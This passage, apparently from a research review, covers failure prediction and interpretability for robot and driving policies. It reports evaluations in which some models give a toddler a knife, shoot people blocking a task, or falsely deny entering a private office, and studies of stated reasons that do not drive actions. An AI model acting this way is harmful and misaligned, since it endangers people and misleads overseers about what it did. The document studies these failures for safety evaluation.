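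This hypothesis is useful, and the researchers could not have formed it from the success rates alone. The maps are weak evidence for it, however. Summing the readout tokens can hide changes that affect the action. If a region changes one number from 1 to 3 and another from 3 to 1, the sum stays the same, but the action might reverse. Grad-CAM also discards regions that lower $y$, which makes sense for a class score, but a lower sum of readout tokens has no particular meaning. The researchers also stretched every map to the same range, so a weak response can look as bright as a strong one.

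The maps changed when the researchers randomised the transformer's weights, so the maps depend on what Octo learned. But the researchers judged them by eye, on images from the simulator and two real demonstrations, and treated some unexpected maps as outliers. Training a probe to read the target's position from the readout tokens in simulation would test the vision diagnosis more directly. If that diagnosis is right, the probe should do much worse on Octo-base than on Octo-small. To test the language diagnosis, one could change the instruction and measure how much Octo-small's tokens change.

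### An early warning for OpenVLA

A probe can run much faster than ISS, and its designers don't have to decide which pixels should matter. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) recorded activations from OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, as it attempted five LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

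A linear probe was trained to recognise steps shortly before a failure, using three of the network's 32 blocks. Its accuracy is given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step from just before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen earlier step, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe scored 0.972 on the failed episodes with the black rectangle. A simpler method, which measured how much the policy's actions varied under small changes to the image, scored 0.496.

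High AUROC doesn't guarantee useful warnings, because steps just before a failure are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps come just before a failure. A probe that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 49 false alarms, so only 27% of its warnings are correct. Mahato and Ren saw a similar problem. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on normal images, the best probe started an average of 3.3 warnings per episode with normal images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the average includes episodes that failed.

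The training and test episodes had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, as Mahato and Ren point out, so the 0.972 also doesn't measure how well the probe predicts failures in new episodes. When they moved the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored 0.689, which is still above chance but much lower.

The probe's predictions may partly reflect how long the episode has lasted, because the researchers recorded a failure at the time limit if no other failure event occurred. If every failure were a timeout at the same step, a step counter would score a perfect 1. Comparing the probe with a step counter would show how much this matters. Oddly, the policy had no failures in 100 episodes with changed image colours, although it had failed 43 times with normal images.

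### Learning from the steps before a failure

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger probe, VLA-TuG, a stricter test. The probe is a recurrent network trained on activations from π0.5 and GR00T. The dataset has 3,180 simulated episodes, including 1,537 failures. Gemini, a general-purpose model, used the videos to label when each failure began and what kind it was.

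An alarm counts as early only if it comes no later than the start of the failure. The researchers plotted the share of failures detected early against the share of successful episodes with a false alarm, then averaged the curve over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Flagging random episodes at the first step would score 20% on this measure.

In simulation, VLA-TuG scored between 67% and 75% on new episodes of familiar tasks and between 39% and 48% on unseen tasks. VLA-TuG and SAFE-LSTM, an earlier probe, scored almost the same on one set of new tasks (40.2% and 40.4%), but VLA-TuG did better when the test required an entirely new skill (39.0% and 30.1%). On a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unseen ones, not far above random flagging.

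The score on new skills depended heavily on how the researchers labelled the training steps. VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed episode up to the failure. When the researchers instead labelled every step of a failed episode as a sign of failure, the score fell from 39.0% to 21.6%. This is probably because steps recorded after a robot drops a cup are easy to recognise but don't show what a robot looks like when it is about to drop one.

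### How far the error bounds hold

A probe needs a threshold to raise an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues choose it with *Learn-then-Test*, a statistical method for finding a threshold that meets, with 90% confidence, both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. If no threshold passes, the method does not certify one.

To pass the test, a threshold's false-alarm rate on the calibration data must be well below the permitted maximum. Suppose the data contain 80 successful episodes and the maximum is 15%. With the researchers' settings, a threshold passes only if it raises a false alarm in at most 3 of the 80, or under 4%. A threshold with a true rate of 15% would be too likely to produce a count as low as four by chance.

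The confidence level applies only to episodes like those in the calibration data, so it is not guaranteed to hold for unseen tasks. In 14 runs on unseen tasks, the researchers compared Learn-then-Test with two other ways of choosing a threshold, both of which control only false alarms. The second to fourth columns of the table are for Learn-then-Test, and its percentages cover only the runs it certified.

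| Maximum false-alarm rate | Runs certified | False-alarm limit held | Early-detection target held | Limit held, max-conformal | Limit held, functional conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
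| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarise this by saying that their bounds held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of seven certified runs and covers only false alarms. The 21% excludes the strictest limit, where max-conformal held in half the runs. It also excludes the 29% for functional conformal.

The comparison also favours Learn-then-Test because it can exclude difficult runs. A fairer comparison would include only the runs it certified. Part of Learn-then-Test's advantage comes from raising fewer alarms. With a 15% limit, it gave false alarms in 10% of successful episodes on unseen tasks and caught 27% of failures early, while Max-conformal gave false alarms in 26% and caught 51% of failures early. Which method is better depends on how serious a missed failure is.

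Refusing to certify a threshold is still useful, because it warns an engineer that the probe can't meet the targets. The two targets together also give a lower limit on the probability that an alarm is correct:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})\ge\frac{\rho\beta}{\rho\beta+(1-\rho)\alpha}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of episodes that fail, $\beta$ the minimum early-detection rate and $\alpha$ the maximum false-alarm rate. With $\alpha=0.20$, $\beta=0.35$ and about 58% of episodes failing, as in these data, at least 71% of alarms should be correct. If only 5% of episodes failed, that minimum would drop to 8%. A probe that works well on a policy that often fails could therefore give mostly false alarms on a reliable one.

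### Detecting a failure and explaining it

VLA-TuG also predicts what kind of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object, but it is much worse at this than at detecting failures. The researchers merged the rarest kinds, leaving seven, so random guessing would be right 14% of the time. On unseen simulated tasks, VLA-TuG's prediction at its first alarm was right 20% to 26% of the time, with each kind weighted equally. Its top three predictions included the right kind 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing.

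A correct failure label doesn't necessarily identify the cause. "Wrong object" was the most common failure in the largest dataset, at 37%. The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut would both get this label, but fixing them requires different training data. Learning to name failures also didn't consistently help the probe detect them. When its training left out both naming failures and describing the robot's current action, the probe scored 43.6% on new skills, slightly higher than when both were included.

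Mahato and Ren acknowledge that a probe might detect failures from something that doesn't cause them, such as a generally unfamiliar image or slow progress. They suggest comparing their probe with a detector that uses only the images. If the two did equally well, the probe would still be useful as an alarm, but researchers would learn little about the policy from it.

An alarm can help without an explanation if someone knows how to respond. In two demonstrations, VLA-TuG paused a robot before it dropped a bowl in the wrong compartment or missed a toy mushroom, and the robot succeeded after its arm was nudged towards the right place. The nudge required knowing where the arm should go, and Podolinsky and colleagues didn't measure how often pausing and nudging works.

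### What people predict after watching an agent

People can also try to predict failures by watching the agent. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, using an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a simple four-room world. In the test, the agent started in a different room and usually failed.

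Ordinary videos of the agent in training never show it in the other room. Frost and colleagues therefore paused the agent, let a second policy steer it somewhere unusual, and then let the original agent continue. They call the resulting videos *counterfactual trajectories*. Online participants watched ten videos, then saw the agent in its new starting room and chose which of three continuations was real.

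| Videos shown | Chose the right continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random training episodes | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Moments when the agent was most certain | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time in the first task. The counterfactual videos were significantly better than the other videos, but mainly because the other videos misled people. Participants who had only seen the agent succeed may have expected it to succeed everywhere, and one of the wrong continuations showed a successful agent. In the second task, which had different participants, the differences weren't statistically significant.

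The first task had only 10 participants per group and the second had 17 to 21, and the participants probably knew little about reinforcement learning. Engineers with more time might do better. Still, the world was very simple, and the counterfactual videos showed the agent in the same room used for the test.

The method suits shifts in which the agent starts from a state it could have reached in training. It may also work if the scene changes but the agent's internal representation hardly does, or if the dynamics change in only a few places. In the last case, people still can't predict the change itself, only what the agent does afterwards. Frost and colleagues don't expect the method to help when the new starting point was unreachable in training or when the dynamics change everywhere. Moving the coin in *CoinRun* creates a starting point that was unreachable in training, so no counterfactual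 video from ordinary levels could show the agent running past the moved coin.

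## General-purpose models controlling robots, and their own accounts of what they did

Every robot policy described so far trained on demonstrations or practised its task in a simulator. In September 2026, researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that handles text, code and images, could steer a robot arm without either kind of training. As it works, such a model can also describe in writing what its cameras show and give a reason for its next movement, and it can answer questions afterwards. Heatmaps and probes don't provide this kind of explanation.

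### How a chat model moves an arm

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to 2022, when Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while other software made the movements. In 2023, Google researchers produced the first vision-language-action model by further training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A general-purpose model that controls a robot directly does so without that extra training.

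*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and *Embodied Interpretability*, describes one way for a general-purpose model to control a robot. At each turn, the model receives images from three cameras, the positions of both arms, and a history of its own notes and earlier moves. It then calls one of two tools. One moves either or both grippers to a chosen position and orientation, and the other ends a hopeless episode. The model has no ready-made command for picking things up. Ordinary geometry software converts the target into joint movements, or rejects the target if it can't find a path. After the movement, the model receives new images and is told how far the gripper ended up from its target.

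The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the testers do no robot training of their own. OpenAI may still have included robot data when it trained Astra.

Earlier models did badly at direct control. When Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, let several models steer an arm this way, the best completed 5.5% of their LIBERO tasks and many completed none. The models did much better when they supervised a pretrained VLA. Even then, the pair usually did worse than the VLA alone, though the strongest models helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do.

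### Success rates in late 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks and 50 episodes per task. They compared its success rates with those of 40 specialised policies, of which DM0.5 scored highest.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
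| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Long | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% | 0.9% |

Astra led by a wide margin on the generalisation tasks, which combine standard and randomised scenes. This makes sense if it never trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, because it would not have learned to rely on their usual layout. Its results on individual tasks were uneven. It arranged the largest number in 60% of episodes, compared with 4.7% for the best specialised policy, but built a tower in only 2%, compared with 78.7%. In one episode it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

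The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages and the specialised policies didn't. But GPT-5.5 almost always failed with the same text and tools, so they can't explain Astra's success.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised ten tasks on a simulated humanoid, five episodes per task, and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every toy piano and abacus episode, but no model managed to leave even one item of laundry in the washing machine.

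The robotics company XDOF ran a similar comparison on physical two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose models rank first and second among all robot policies, although most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

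These models are also slow. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes a 30-second run on a simulated humanoid that took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The researchers kept pausing the simulator during that time, whereas a real robot would have fallen over.

Most of the failures that researchers describe are capability failures, in which the model picks the right object but handles it badly. A pilot test in *VICTR* (2026) found that Astra planned well but was held back by physical execution. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* gives an example from another simulated benchmark. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands once the instructions mentioned the handles. In that case, at least, the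 model's vision was good enough, and it lacked only the knowledge of how to hold the pot.

### The same situations in text and in simulation

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested the five latest generally available versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in six everyday scenarios. They presented each scenario both as a written hypothetical and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot.

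The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but much less safe in simulation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The statistical uncertainty in these rates is about 10 percentage points either way.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to elicit failures, and they stress that the results don't reflect how often failures happen in the real world. They conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how well safety carries over to robots.

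Their diagnosis is that the models often fail to understand their surroundings. This is plausible in the knife case. When a written scenario mentions a toddler and a knife, the model only has to judge whether to give the toddler the knife. In simulation, it first has to recognise both from images. Suppose a model acts safely in 99% of the runs where it recognises the danger, but recognises it in only 70% of runs and carries on with the task in the rest. It would fail in about 31% of runs, close to the rate for Haiku 5.5, even though its judgement was almost always sound.

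Unlike a written question, a simulation also requires the model to act over many steps while it works out how to move, and it may lose track of safety on the way. Inserting a correct description of the scene at every step would distinguish this explanation from misperception. If the model then stopped delivering knives, the cause was misperception.

Misperception can't fully explain why Fable 5.1 denied entering the office, though it could explain why the model went in or was unsure where it had been. In each of the 62 runs, the model at least suspected it had entered and still denied it, so its answer was more definite than its information allowed. The combined figure doesn't separate runs where the model knew it had entered and gave a false report from runs where it only suspected this and left out its doubt, though the first is worse.

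Other dangerous behaviour doesn't look like misperception. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models steered a simulated delivery robot from its camera images. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A model that shoots the person in its way and then finishes the delivery has probably perceived the scene correctly, so better vision wouldn't prevent this.

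### What a verbal account adds to a heatmap

A heatmap of the office run could show that the pixels of a door affected the robot's next step, but not whether the model identified the room behind it as a private office or a kitchen, or whether it was uncertain. Text can express both, and can also refer to things outside the current image, such as an instruction or a room the robot left a minute ago. In the *VICTR* pilot, Astra had to cite the parts of earlier demonstrations that informed each movement, which a heatmap of the camera image couldn't do.

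Such an account may be wrong, however. Suppose a robot picks up a knife and the model writes that it is carrying a spoon. If the model mistook the knife for a spoon, the sentence correctly reports how it read the image but is wrong about the world, and comparing the text with the scene exposes the error. If the model had identified the knife and wrote "spoon" anyway, the false report is more worrying, and catching it requires some record of what the model had recognised, such as its earlier notes.

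A stated reason can also be true without having influenced the action. The robot's path might depend entirely on its last few movements, while the text gives a sensible reason that happens to fit. Reading the text more carefully wouldn't reveal this, but in the *VICTR* pilot, one could test for it by deleting a demonstration that Astra cited and checking whether Astra moves differently.

Researchers first developed such tests for language models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a 2023 study in which researchers added mistakes to a model's written reasoning, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. An April 2025 study found that reasoning models don't always state their actual reasoning. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) raises the same concern about driving models, whose text may explain an action afterwards without having determined it,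 and calls for testing this through interventions.

### Rewriting a driving model's reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran such tests on four driving models. Each writes a reason, such as "nudge right due to the stopped truck", and then outputs the path the car should take. The researchers stopped each model after it wrote its reason, replaced that reason and let the model continue with the same camera images.

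Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta=D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},a_{\text{original}})$$

Here $a$ is a path and $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If a rewritten reason moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 m. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

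The middle columns of the table give $\Delta$ as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. For unedited runs in which the model stated that it would go left or right, the last column shows how often the path ended on that side.

| Model and test scenes | Reason deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Path ends on stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 187 of 202 |
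| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 0.9% | −0.7% | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Replacing the text with meaningless filler of the same length also changed their paths more than replacing the decision in it did. ORION's planner doesn't receive the text directly, which may be why its stated reason has so little effect. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responded substantially to every change of meaning. It shares its architecture with Alpamayo-R1 but had additional reinforcement learning, which probably made the difference.

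Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving, which seems too strong for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, and a new decision could require only a fifth of its effect. The rewritten decisions moved the end of this model's path by about 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, enough to pass a parked truck on the other side. However, the distances don't show whether the car moved in the direction the new text called for.

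The edited text also contradicts what the cameras show. If a model wrote "stop for the pedestrian" and that sentence was changed to "the path ahead is clear", the model would still be right to stop. A small effect may therefore mean that the model relies on the image when text and image conflict, even if its written reasons matter when the two agree.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a different result for the same model, Alpamayo-1.5. It gave the model reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and found no measurable influence on the model's path, even without camera images. For a second model, OpenREAD, a small influence appeared only without the images. The paper calls the reasoning "ornamental". Manalu and colleagues edited the model's own sentence, while *CausalDriveBench* supplied unrelated behaviours that may have been implausible in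 the scene. Running both sets of edits through the same code would show whether this difference explains the disagreement.

### When words and movements agree

AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 93% of the DriveLM cases, yet rewriting its stated decision had a fairly small effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to rewritten decisions, but its path ended on the stated side only 46% of the time, which is about chance. A match between a model's stated decision and its path is therefore poor evidence that the statement caused the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the stated decision and the turn.

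The low figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may be partly due to how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They judged it by where the path ended, but the examples they show from this model are small adjustments within a lane. A car that moves slightly right around a truck on a road that bends left will still end up on the left. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be fairer in such cases.

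The researchers also tested whether the models' stated reasons depend on the image. They took scenes in which a model had named an object as its reason, erased the object from the video along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The models never wrote about an erased object as if it were still there, which is good evidence that they don't simply invent the objects they cite.

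The path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described a plan to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the truck disappeared, the text described a plan to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't count how often this happened.

Erasing an object requires no access to a model's weights or hidden reasoning, so the same test would work on Astra or Claude. In the toddler scenario, a researcher could replace the knife with a spoon and compare both the robot's movements and the model's account of them. If the account changed but the robot still delivered the object in the same way, the model could tell the knife from the spoon, but the difference did not affect what it did.
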